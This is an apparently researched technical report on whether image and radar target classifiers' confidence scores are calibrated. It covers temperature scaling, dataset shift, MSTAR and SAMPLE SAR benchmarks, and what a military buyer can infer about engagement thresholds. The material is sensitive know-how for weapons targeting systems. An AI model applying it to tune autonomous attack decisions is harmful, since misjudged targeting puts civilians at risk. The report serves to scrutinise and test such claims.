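Researchers who study calibration on public photograph collections have plenty of test images. CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny color photographs in 100 classes, includes 10,000 labelled test images. That is enough to measure calibration precisely, then measure it again after blurring the images or replacing them with images from another source. These experiments can't verify a particular vendor's classifier, but they show what tends to go wrong with the confidence scores of similar networks.

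### The 2017 experiments

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues later tested much larger networks on six photograph datasets and several text datasets, and most had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4 and 10 percent. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

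The table gives some of their results before and after temperature scaling, a simple form of recalibration:

| Images | Layers in network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Cars (196 makes and models) | 50 | 4.3% | 2.35% |
| House numbers | 152 | 0.44% | 0.17% |

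Guo and colleagues also found that ECE rose when they added layers to a network, widened its layers, or weakened the penalty that keeps weights small. They say they can't claim that these choices cause miscalibration, but one training run supports their explanation that prolonged training inflates the scores. Late in that run, log loss on test images, which measures the quality of the probabilities, got worse while the error rate still fell from 29 to 27 percent.

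*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) supports this account. The researchers tracked ECE while training two image networks and a language model. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. One image network was best calibrated at epoch 60 of 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. By the end of training, it scored images that had received low scores at epoch 60 almost as high as the easy ones.

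Xie and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty for moving too far from its own early predictions and image features. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 3.36 to 0.54 percent with no loss of accuracy. When they used a late version of the network as the reference instead, ECE was 2.14 percent. This comparison is better evidence for the explanation than a training curve alone, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

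### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every raw value from the network's last layer by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

score of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

A temperature (T) above 1 lowers the highest score, and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the predicted labels stay the same. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images held back from training, and this takes a fraction of a second.

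Suppose a classifier with two classes, military and civilian, gives every held-out image a winning score of 0.90, but only 75 percent of the labels are right. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. With two classes, dividing the raw values by T takes the T-th root of the odds. The square root of 9 is 3, so the best temperature is 2. The developer then applies it to every later image:

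| Original score | Score with T = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 |

If the engagement threshold were 0.99, this correction would hold back every detection that originally scored between 0.99 and 0.9999. Recalibration doesn't change labels, but it can change which objects a system puts forward for attack, so testers have to evaluate the recalibrated version.

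Adjusting the single number T works surprisingly well. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full table of adjustments between classes. With 100 classes, they had to fit about 10,000 numbers on 5,000 held-out images. The 110-layer network's ECE rose from 16.53 to 25.49 percent because the correction overfitted those images.

Temperature scaling can leave the scores for rare targets miscalibrated, because a single temperature corrects the average over all classes and the common classes dominate that average. In the earlier example where the errors on tanks and launchers cancel, temperature scaling would have nothing to correct, and the launcher scores would stay too high. A separate correction for launchers would need held-out launcher images, and the vendor couldn't fairly test the correction on the same images used to fit it. Forty images are too few for both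 fitting and testing.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual calibration methods for treating all predictions alike, however likely each is to be wrong. They sort predictions by how closely each image resembles held-out images that the network labelled correctly, then lower the confidence scores of the doubtful group. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the number of wrong labels with high confidence and achieved a competitive ECE, but the method deliberately makes some scores too low.

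### Newer networks are not always overconfident

Not every neural network is overconfident. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the best image networks of the time were much better calibrated than their predecessors. These networks included vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to the others. It seemed that improving accuracy might be enough to solve overconfidence.

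*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer network designs with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the trend toward overconfidence had not continued. The newer networks were worse calibrated because their confidence scores were too low. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, labelled 86.2 percent of the images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percent. An older vision transformer labelled 81.8 percent correctly and had an ECE of 3.8 percent. Temperature scaling corrected most of the problem, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 percent and the vision transformer's to 2.1 percent.

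A buyer ranking the two uncorrected networks by ECE would prefer the older one. But ConvNeXt's kind of error is less dangerous in a system that attacks when scores are high. Hekler and colleagues make a similar point about medicine.

A buyer can't tell whether a vendor's classifier will be overconfident, underconfident or neither just from knowing that it is modern and pretrained. Developers train foundation models on very large general collections and then adapt them to a task. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes two well-known ones, CLIP and SigLIP, as underconfident. These models label an image by measuring its similarity to text descriptions, and the raw similarities turn into nearly equal probabilities for all classes. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu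 and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, and its ECE was only 0.75 percent.

### What happens when the images change

All of those results come from test images that resemble the training images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens under dataset shift. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even a moderate shift.

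Pretraining has reduced the problem but not removed it. Zhang and colleagues tested their vision transformer on copies of the CIFAR images corrupted in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. They also trained it to find tumors in tissue images and tested it on images from different hospitals, where staff had prepared and scanned the tissue differently.

| Test | Accuracy, familiar images | ECE, familiar images | Accuracy, shifted images | ECE, shifted images |
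|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 98.5% | 0.75% | 90.2% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 90.8% | 3.3% | 73.9% | 9.8% |
| Tumors, new hospitals | 92.3% | 6.7% | 82.4% | 16.3% |

Of the three tests, the hospital test is probably the most similar to a military change of sensor, because the equipment differs while the object stays the same. Accuracy fell by ten percentage points, but many confidence scores stayed high, so ECE rose by almost as much.

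A change in the style of image can do far more damage. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, report ECE for a source domain, meaning the kind of images used for training, and for a target domain, the kind the network meets later. Both columns are percentages:

| Source domain → target domain | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Postal digits and house numbers → handwritten digits | 1.54% | 16.2% |
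| Art, cartoons and sketches → photographs | 3.84% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs → sketches of the same 1,000 classes | 1.47% | 55.8% |

The source and target columns may differ in more than the domain. The three source values match, down to the variation over ten runs, the results that Dong and colleagues list elsewhere for networks calibrated with labels from the target domain. Two of the target values match their results for networks with no recalibration. This possible difference hardly affects the main finding, because ordinary temperature scaling only lowered the error on sketches from 55.8 to 53.7 percent, and on photographs from 22.3 to 20.9 percent.

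Dataset shift can improve the calibration of networks that start out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues tested their six networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet and two collections of new photographs. As the corruption got worse, the older networks became more overconfident, while the newer networks' expected calibration error (ECE) fell. The newer networks' confidence had been too low to begin with, and corruption brought their accuracy down closer to it. On one collection of new photographs, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

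That is an advantage, but it isn't evidence that the newer networks recognize unfamiliar images. A vendor could test such a network in light fog and accurately report a low ECE, even though its confidence scores would be too low in clear weather and might be too high in thick fog.

### Why recalibration on familiar data fails

Temperature scaling applies a single correction based on the gap between a classifier's confidence scores and its accuracy on held-out images. When the images change, accuracy usually falls faster than the scores do, so the correction no longer matches the gap.

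A temperature of 2 lowers the two-class classifier's raw confidence of 0.90 to 0.75. If the classifier still gives a raw confidence of 0.90 in fog, but only 60 percent of those predictions are right, the corrected score is 15 percentage points too high. A temperature of about 5.4 would fix this, but finding that value requires labelled images taken in fog.

The correction can also make confidence scores less accurate after a shift. Suppose a different classifier is underconfident, so that 90 percent of the labels it scores at 0.75 are correct on held-out images. The best temperature is 0.5, which raises 0.75 to 0.90. If fog then cuts the share correct to 75 percent, the original score would have been exactly right, because its underconfidence would have offset the drop in accuracy, but the recalibrated score is 15 points too high.

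Temperature scaling seems to make some networks less well calibrated on corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 3.4 percentage points at the worst level of corruption. More elaborate recalibration methods also worsened EVA's calibration at the two highest levels. Zhang and colleagues found larger effects on corrupted images from a 200-class version of ImageNet. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of an ordinarily trained network from 25.8 to 36.2 percent, and that of a network trained with a loss function meant to hold scores down from 15.4 to 47.6 percent.

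Temperature scaling can also reduce calibration error under dataset shift. The same ordinary training on CIFAR-100 gave an ECE of 41.2 percent on corrupted images, and temperature scaling cut it to 13.3 percent. On a collection of household and office objects in four visual styles, it reduced ECE from 18.6 to 3.1 percent in the familiar styles and from 36.5 to 15.1 percent in a new one. Someone who tested only the familiar styles would therefore underestimate the ECE in the new style by about 12 percentage points.

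### Importance weighting

If the vendor has unlabelled images from the place of use, it can try to correct for the difference. Importance weighting gives each held-out image a weight according to how much more common that kind of image is in the new domain:

w(x) = density of image x in the new domain / density of x in the familiar domain

The developer then chooses the temperature that minimizes the weighted log loss:

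(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × (−log of the score given to the correct class of xᵢ)

Suppose a vendor holds back 1,000 labelled images, all scored 0.90:

| Ground | Held-out images | Labels correct | Share in the field | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 900 | 828 (92%) | 10% | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |
| Snow | 100 | 72 (72%) | 90% | 0.9/0.1 = 9 |

Without weighting, 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at 90 percent confidence. Weighting the results to match the field lowers the share correct to (828 × 0.11 + 72 × 9)/1,000, or 74 percent. The vendor has therefore found that the classifier is overconfident by 16 points, without labelling any images from the field.

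Even when importance weighting works, it reduces the effective sample size. The 100 snow images now carry 90 percent of the weight, so the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of only about 123 images. If the held-out set had no snow images, there would be none to weight. Dong and colleagues note that importance weighting is unstable when the ratio of densities is large or has no upper limit, as is usually the case when a sensor records something new.

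It also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. Snow can satisfy this assumption, but a changed base rate generally violates it, as does a new decoy that looks like a launcher. The weights must be estimated from whole images, which is much harder than counting how many show snow.

Dong and colleagues prove that covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged exactly when, at each score, the average true probability of being right is the same in both domains. If 90 percent of the labels scored 0.90 had been right both on bare ground and in snow, the share of snow would not have mattered. Their method uses unlabelled images from the new domain to train the network to meet this condition. Its weakness is that it relies on an extra output of the same network to estimate the true probabilities in the new domain,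 and that output is trained on labels from the familiar domain.

The experiments compare the error that remains after applying several methods. PseudoCal, one of the alternatives, blends images to create artificial stand-ins for the new domain, so its performance depends on how closely they resemble real images from that domain.

| Method | ECE on photographs | ECE on house numbers | ECE on ImageNet sketches |
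|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 22.3% | 61.9% | 55.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.9% | 61.3% | 53.7% |
| Importance weighting | 22.2% | 63.7% | 32.7% |
| PseudoCal | 7.3% | 52.4% | 15.7% |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 6.9% | 21.5% | 12.9% |
| Calibration with labels from the new domain | 3.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Importance weighting helped a lot on sketches, did not help on photographs and made house numbers slightly worse. The best method without new labels still left average errors of 7 to 22 percentage points, far too large for an engagement threshold of 0.99. Only the method in the bottom row had consistently small errors, and it requires a good supply of labelled examples from the place of use, which is what a military buyer is least likely to have.

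### Methods that use no data from the new domain

A vendor may have no images of the next battlefield, not even unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues address this case by removing fine detail from some of the training images, much as heavy JPEG compression does, so that the network relies more on overall shape. Removing detail alone tends to make confidence scores too low on normal images, so they also remove the part of any training step that would worsen calibration on the original images.

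On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the new method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 23.5 to 9.0 percent. The gain was smaller for the household and office objects. When both methods used temperature scaling, ECE on images in an unfamiliar style was 13.9 percent with the new method and 15.1 percent with ordinary training.

The approach assumes that a shift mostly alters fine detail and leaves shape unchanged. This is plausible for noise or a slightly different lens, but less obviously true for radar, where a few bright points can carry much of the information about which vehicle is present.

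### Satellite and aerial images

Experiments on overhead images are closer to military use, though most label whole scenes, such as "harbor" or "airport", rather than individual vehicles. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification for DL*, Skurikhin and colleagues (2023) tested ten networks at Los Alamos National Laboratory on a public collection of images covering 45 types of scene. A US nuclear nonproliferation program funded the work. Pretraining on everyday photographs improved every network's calibration, and the two transformers did best. The researchers also changed the brightness, contrast and rotation of the test images. ResNet50, an older network, nearly matched the transformers on the original images but fell behind on the altered ones, so a test on the originals alone would have missed the difference.

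Lehmann and colleagues applied harsher changes, including simulated cloud, to 16 pretrained networks. Some had learned from satellite or aerial images and others from everyday photographs. One would expect the satellite group to cope better with cloud. On two collections of ordinary color images, the results were:

| Pretraining | ECE, clear images | ECE, severe cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.023 | 0.44 |
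| Everyday photographs | 0.024 | 0.25 |

The two groups were indistinguishable on clear images, but the satellite group, supposedly the more suitable one, was much worse under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues trace this to the networks' internal description of each image. Cloud changed that description less in the satellite group than in the other group, but destroyed just as much of the information needed for the label. The satellite group's scores stayed high because the last layer still received a description similar to that of a familiar image.

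Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks counteracted the damage. A third method, based on a statistical model called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Withholding low-scoring labels didn't help, because at the highest level of cloud almost every label scored high enough to pass the filter, even though average accuracy was 15 percent. A rule that refers images with low-scoring labels to a human analyst would therefore have referred very few.

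One result is more hopeful for changes of place and time. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognize 62 kinds of land use in satellite images and tested it on images from different regions and dates. It was right only 52 percent of the time and had an ECE of 41.9 percent, which temperature scaling reduced to 5.7 percent. This should reassure a buyer less if the images used to set the temperature already included new regions or dates, because the correction would then have been fitted to part of the shift.

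Few vendors could point to better evidence. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that introduce foundation models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a measure of calibration in the sense used here. Where the word "calibration" appeared, it meant calibration of the sensor.

### What photographs cannot show about military sensors

Findings from consumer photographs don't reliably carry over to other kinds of images. Hekler and colleagues repeated their comparison on four medical collections, including X-rays and ultrasound, with between about 800 and 110,000 images each. On these, convolutional networks, an older family that scans an image with small filters, were consistently better calibrated than transformers. Skurikhin and colleagues had found the reverse on overhead scenes. If the better design depends on the type of image, there is little basis for predicting which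 will be better calibrated on radar.

The standard corruptions imitate bad weather and the faults of an ordinary camera, which also differ physically from the changes that affect radar and infrared images. Turning a vehicle by a few degrees can rearrange its bright points in a radar image, and a tank with a warm engine looks different in an infrared image from the same tank after a cold night. A severity level such as fog level 3 on a photograph doesn't correspond to any amount of either change.

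The public collections also tend to have many examples of every class. ImageNet has over a million training images spread fairly evenly over 1,000 classes, and the Los Alamos experiment used a collection with 700 images of each type of scene. An ECE pooled over such a collection doesn't show how well calibrated a classifier would be on a class with 40 examples.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) on photographs is not evidence that a radar classifier is calibrated, even if the photograph classifier uses the same network design. Failures on photographs are more useful because they show what to test. If recalibration can fail when fog is added to a photograph, a vendor that recalibrated its classifier on images from one test range should have to test it on images from another.

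## Experiments on radar target recognition

More than half of the studies on recognizing targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images still use MSTAR, a dataset from the 1990s, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) came from a program of the US defense research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. An aircraft recorded ground vehicles with SAR, which combines echoes gathered along the flight path into an image. Researchers normally use ten classes: two tanks, four lighter armored vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer.

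The full set has 14,557 images, which show the vehicles from all sides and at different depression angles (how steeply the radar points down at the ground). In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks label about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

### Why 99 percent accuracy on MSTAR is weak evidence

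MSTAR's training and test images differ by only two degrees in depression angle, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that they also show the vehicles from almost the same directions. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect of larger changes of angle on ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle. Networks trained at a single depression angle correctly labelled 83 to 89 percent of new images at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

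MSTAR also contains very few vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists 14 vehicles across the ten classes, with only one vehicle for eight of the classes. For example, the T-62 tank in the test images is the same tank as in the training images, so the test can't distinguish a network that recognizes T-62s in general from one that recognizes only that tank, perhaps by its dents or equipment.

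The ground around the vehicle is the best-documented problem. Shaya blanked out a square around each vehicle, which left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide in the MSTAR images, then trained and tested networks on what remained. Shaya also did the reverse, keeping the vehicle and blanking out the ground. The table gives the accuracy of the same network design in each case:

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
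|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A network can identify nearly three quarters of the MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them, with the vehicles themselves hidden. In new scenes, relying on the ground hurts accuracy, which rises by 8 percentage points when the ground is hidden. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the ground even more, reaching 79.2 percent accuracy on MSTAR from the grass alone. A vendor's statement that its network was pretrained on radar images is therefore no reassurance that the network doesn't rely on the ground.

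Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, explain how a network can use the grass around a vehicle to identify its class. The MSTAR scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the vegetation affect how strongly it reflects radar. Each class has its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and this ratio is similar in the training and test images. Li and colleagues estimated how much the vehicle, its shadow and the ground each contributed to correct labels in eight networks, and the ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. Randomizing the brightness ratio made the networks rely less on the ground, which is good evidence that the ratio was part of the reason they relied on it.

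Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, adds that MSTAR images are easy to classify because each shows one centered vehicle with little clutter. Milligan considers MSTAR useful for building and debugging classifiers but "a poor dataset for validating operational robustness". That seems right, but the paper's main comparison is unreliable. It reports 93 percent accuracy on MSTAR and 41 percent on ATRNet-STAR, but the ATRNet-STAR results are for MSTAR's ten military classes, and the dataset that Liu and colleagues released has only civilian vehicles. The MSTAR results also cover only seven classes, one of which is a reference object rather than a vehicle. The T-72 is not among the seven, so a network trained on them could not have identified one. Shaya's experiments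 are much stronger evidence for Milligan's criticism of MSTAR.

The shortcut affects confidence scores too. As long as the grass matches, a network that relies on it will usually be right, and its high scores will match its accuracy. It can therefore have a low expected calibration error (ECE) on MSTAR and still be badly overconfident at another site. Shaya recorded labels but not scores, so the ECE can't be calculated, but it must be at least the difference between the average score and the accuracy. At 22.8 percent accuracy, a network with an average score of 0.90 would have an ECE of at least 0.67.

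One of Shaya's experiments resembles the case of a rare target. When networks trained only on images at 15 degrees were tested at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 percent. Shaya then added training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 classes, without changing the total number of images per class. Accuracy on the other ten classes fell to 9.0 percent, and the networks assigned 89.5 percent of the images from those ten classes to one of the 30. They had apparently learned to assign any image at 60 degrees to a class that had training images at that angle.

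If a launcher were one of the missing classes, most of the mistakes would appear under labels such as "tank" or "truck", so a tester who checked only detections labelled "launcher" would miss them. Shaya calls such mistakes "confident misidentifications", although the experiment didn't measure confidence. The paper suggests a remedy that doesn't use confidence scores. The radar operator knows the depression angle, so software can refer an image to an analyst whenever a possible class has no training images near that angle.

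### Training on synthetic images

A developer without enough measured images can compute synthetic ones from 3D models of the vehicles. In 2019 AFRL released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), which pairs measured radar images with synthetic images of the same vehicles from the same angles. The public part has 1,345 pairs in ten classes, five of which are also among the usual ten MSTAR classes. In the usual experiment, a network trains on 806 synthetic images at 14 to 16 degrees, then labels 539 measured images at 17 degrees.

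Synthetic and real radar images differ even when the geometry matches. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes the synthetic background as a uniform random rough surface that differs noticeably from real ground in graininess and brightness. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher trained more than thirty network designs on the synthetic images and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the images were prepared. Keeping only the 400 brightest pixels and reducing them to six brightness levels generally gave better accuracy than just rescaling the pixel values. Because results varied between training runs, Kreucher trained each network 100 times. A calibration result for one trained network and one preparation method may therefore not apply to a different trained network or method.

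*Deep Learning Based Advanced SAR Automatic Target Recognition Algorithms*, a talk by IEEE AESS, reports 95 percent accuracy on measured images after training only on synthetic ones. The work used SAMPLE and a collection of civilian vehicles.

But SAMPLE is a favorable case. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that AFRL matched the synthetic images to the actual vehicles using detailed information about them, which a developer is unlikely to have in operational use. The images also cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, and no class includes a variant. AFRL also shifted the measured images to put the vehicles in exactly the same positions as in the synthetic ones. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* used synthetic images that differed substantially from the real vehicles, and its best method reached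 75 percent accuracy on MSTAR. Its test images were also different from SAMPLE's, so the mismatch between synthetic images and real vehicles may not explain the whole gap from 95 percent.

A drop of that size would matter greatly for calibration, and recalibration on held-out synthetic images can't correct for it. If accuracy fell to 75 percent on measured images and the average score fell only to 0.95, the ECE would be at least 0.20. The developer needs labelled measured images to discover this, but used synthetic images because labelled measured ones were lacking.

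In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (2024), Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio transfer a network from other data to measured radar images, using only a small amount of measured data for both training and calibration. They consider cases where every object belongs to a known class and cases where some do not. In the abstract, they claim calibrated scores but give no ECE, number of measured images or number of test images, so the abstract can't support a vendor's claim by itself. The published abstract of their earlier talk, *Predicting calibrated confidence intervals for open set SAR target classification* (2023), contains no results.

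The 2024 paper also turns the scores into prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of possible labels, such as "tank or truck", long enough to include the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 95 percent. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) explains that this guarantee requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same population in no particular order.

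A new site or sensor would generally break that condition. Even when it holds, the rate is an average over all objects. In a population of 95 tanks and 5 launchers, the sets could include the right label for every tank and none of the launchers and still reach 95 percent.

### Calibration measured on MSTAR

Researchers have worried about confidence in radar target recognition since at least 2003, when *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, from Sandia National Laboratories, said that the need for a clear measure had generally been "overlooked or ignored". Published calibration errors for military radar images are still scarce. Lee and Kim (2025) report the most detailed ones in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained three networks on 3,671 MSTAR images and tested them on 3,502.

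Their recalibration method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions for a new case from similar earlier ones. For each image with a known label, they calculate

r = c − s

where s is the confidence score and c is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Gaussian process learns to predict r from s and from the network's internal description of the image. For a new image, the corrected score is s plus the predicted r. Earlier versions took the description from a single layer of the network, while Lee and Kim combine all the layers.

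The last column of this table gives a range because they tried two ways of condensing each layer's output:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE, no recalibration | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, layered Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008–0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.030–0.032 |
| AConvNet | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.085–0.122 |

The three networks were trained on the same images, yet the worst network's ECE is 17 times that of the best. A vendor therefore can't use ConvNet's result as evidence that a different network is well calibrated. AConvNet is the most instructive case because it labelled 98.6 percent of the validation images correctly, and a developer would have looked at those images before delivery. One pass through the training data earlier, its accuracy on the test images had been 93.3 percent.

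Temperature scaling doubled ConvNet's ECE. The network had labelled every validation image correctly, so the log loss kept falling as the scores rose, and the procedure produced a temperature of 0.031. Dividing by 0.031 multiplies the raw values by about 32, which pushes nearly every score to 1. The resulting ECE of 0.0209 is almost exactly the network's error rate of 0.0208, as expected when the scores are all close to 1. When a network makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the developer has no errors from which to estimate how often it will be wrong.

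Lee and Kim's method helped AConvNet substantially, but the evidence that it helps ConvNet is thin. On ConvNet, one way of condensing the layers reduced the ECE from 0.011 to 0.008, while the other raised it to 0.014. The way that worked better for ConvNet and AConvNet was the worse one for ResNet-18. Lee and Kim object that users of single-layer methods can identify the best layer only from the test labels, but the same objection applies to choosing how to condense the layers.

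Lee and Kim may have misstated the angles of their images. They put the training images at 15 degrees and the test images at 17 and 30 degrees, but 3,671 is the number of images at 17 degrees in the standard split. This makes it hard to tell how much the test images differed from the training images.

In *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the related task of predicting which labels will be wrong. During training, they create artificial classes with deliberately uncertain labels so the network encounters objects outside its list. In use, their method scores how well the network can identify each object. The abstract reports better results than other methods on two popular datasets but gives neither an ECE nor the number of test images. Even good failure prediction wouldn't show that the scores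 are calibrated, because it only requires correct labels to score higher than wrong ones.

### A comparison from car radar

The clearest radar evidence about a change of scene comes from automotive research. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) mounted a radar on a test vehicle and drove it past seven kinds of object, including cars, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. They trained ten copies of a network on 192,186 samples from one scene. They then tested the networks on 22,954 samples from another drive through the same scene and 33,895 from a second scene, which had a different layout and driving pattern, and different models of some objects, such as the cars and bicycles.

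Accuracy fell from 81.7 percent in the familiar scene to 59.4 percent in the new one. The average score of the wrong labels didn't fall at all. It was 0.82 in the familiar scene and 0.85 in the new one. Patel and colleagues also tried three kinds of recalibration, using 2,446 held-out samples from the familiar scene:

| Recalibration | ECE, familiar scene | ECE, new scene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 |
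| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 |
| I-Max, which groups scores into bins | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 |

All three methods improved calibration in both scenes, so recalibrating on familiar data was worthwhile. But I-Max's ECE was 0.011 in the familiar scene, as good as ConvNet's on MSTAR, and 14 times as high in the new scene. A vendor who tested only in the familiar scene would also have chosen I-Max over the Gaussian process, even though the Gaussian process did better in the new scene.

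The networks gave very high confidence scores to five objects they had not been trained on, including sandbags and concrete blocks. When Patel and colleagues added increasingly severe artificial disturbances to the radar signal, average accuracy fell from 76 to 37 percent, but the scores stayed high. A follow-up, *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), greatly improved calibration by making the training labels less certain, by an amount that depended on each object's distance or the strength of its echo. This might also work for military radar, where the distance is usually known.

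Car radar differs from SAR in range, resolution and the kind of image it produces, so none of these numbers applies to a target classifier. But they do show that overconfidence in a new scene isn't limited to photographs.

### How many images support each claim

A buyer interested in one type of vehicle needs to know how many test images of it fall in each range of scores. With five score bands, and images spread evenly over classes and bands, the counts would be:

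| Test set | Images | Classes | Per class | Per class and band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, Lee and Kim | 3,502 | 10 | 350 | 70 |
| SAMPLE, public split | 539 | 10 | 54 | 11 |
| Car radar, familiar scene | 22,954 | 7 | 3,279 | 656 |
| Car radar, new scene | 33,895 | 7 | 4,842 | 968 |

The real distribution is much less even, because accurate networks give most images a high score. ConvNet's average score must be within 0.011 of its accuracy, so it is at least 0.968, or at most 0.032 below 1. Any image that scores under 0.8 is more than 0.2 below 1, so at most about 16 percent can score that low. That leaves at most 56 images per class for the four bands below 0.8, or an average of 14 in each. ConvNet's maximum calibration error of 0.66 comes from a bin with no more than 55 images, since a fuller bin would have made the ECE higher.

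Lee and Kim's test is large enough to show that ConvNet's scores are close to its accuracy on average, and that AConvNet's are far too high. It does not establish that the best recalibration improved on ConvNet, because the improvement is only 0.0026 and the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.0024 from chance alone.

For a single class, 350 images would be enough to distinguish 95 percent accuracy from 90 percent, but distinguishing 99 percent from 98 would take about 800. Both figures assume independent images, and most MSTAR classes consist of repeated views of one vehicle. Lee and Kim do not report calibration error for individual classes.

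SAMPLE supports weaker conclusions. If a network labelled 54 images "T-72" and every label was right, a tester could conclude only that at least 94.6 percent of such labels are correct, at the 95 percent statistical confidence level, so no study that relies on the public split can confirm a score of 0.99 for one class of vehicle. The car radar test has plenty of samples, and its ECE rose by 0.19 in the new scene, several times the variation of about 0.04 among the ten networks. However, its samples repeatedly cover a limited number of physical objects.

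None of these studies reports calibration on a new sensor. Lee and Kim's test included no new site and, judging by the image counts, no new vehicle variants. The abstracts by Chakravarthy and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues mention unknown classes, but not a new site or a new variant of a known vehicle. Only Patel and colleagues tested a new scene and new models of familiar objects, but they changed both at once, so their results don't separate the two effects.

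Researchers could fill some of these gaps with existing data. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe an MSTAR test in which a network trains on one BMP-2 and one T-72 and is then tested on others. ATRNet-STAR has an official split by scene, with 77,791 test images, or about 1,900 per class. It also has a split by radar band, which is closer to a change of sensor. To measure calibration on any of these, researchers would have to save the confidence scores along with the labels. But the ATRNet-STAR vehicles are all civilian, so a vendor would have to retrain its classifier on them first, and the result would apply to the vendor's method rather than the product it delivers.

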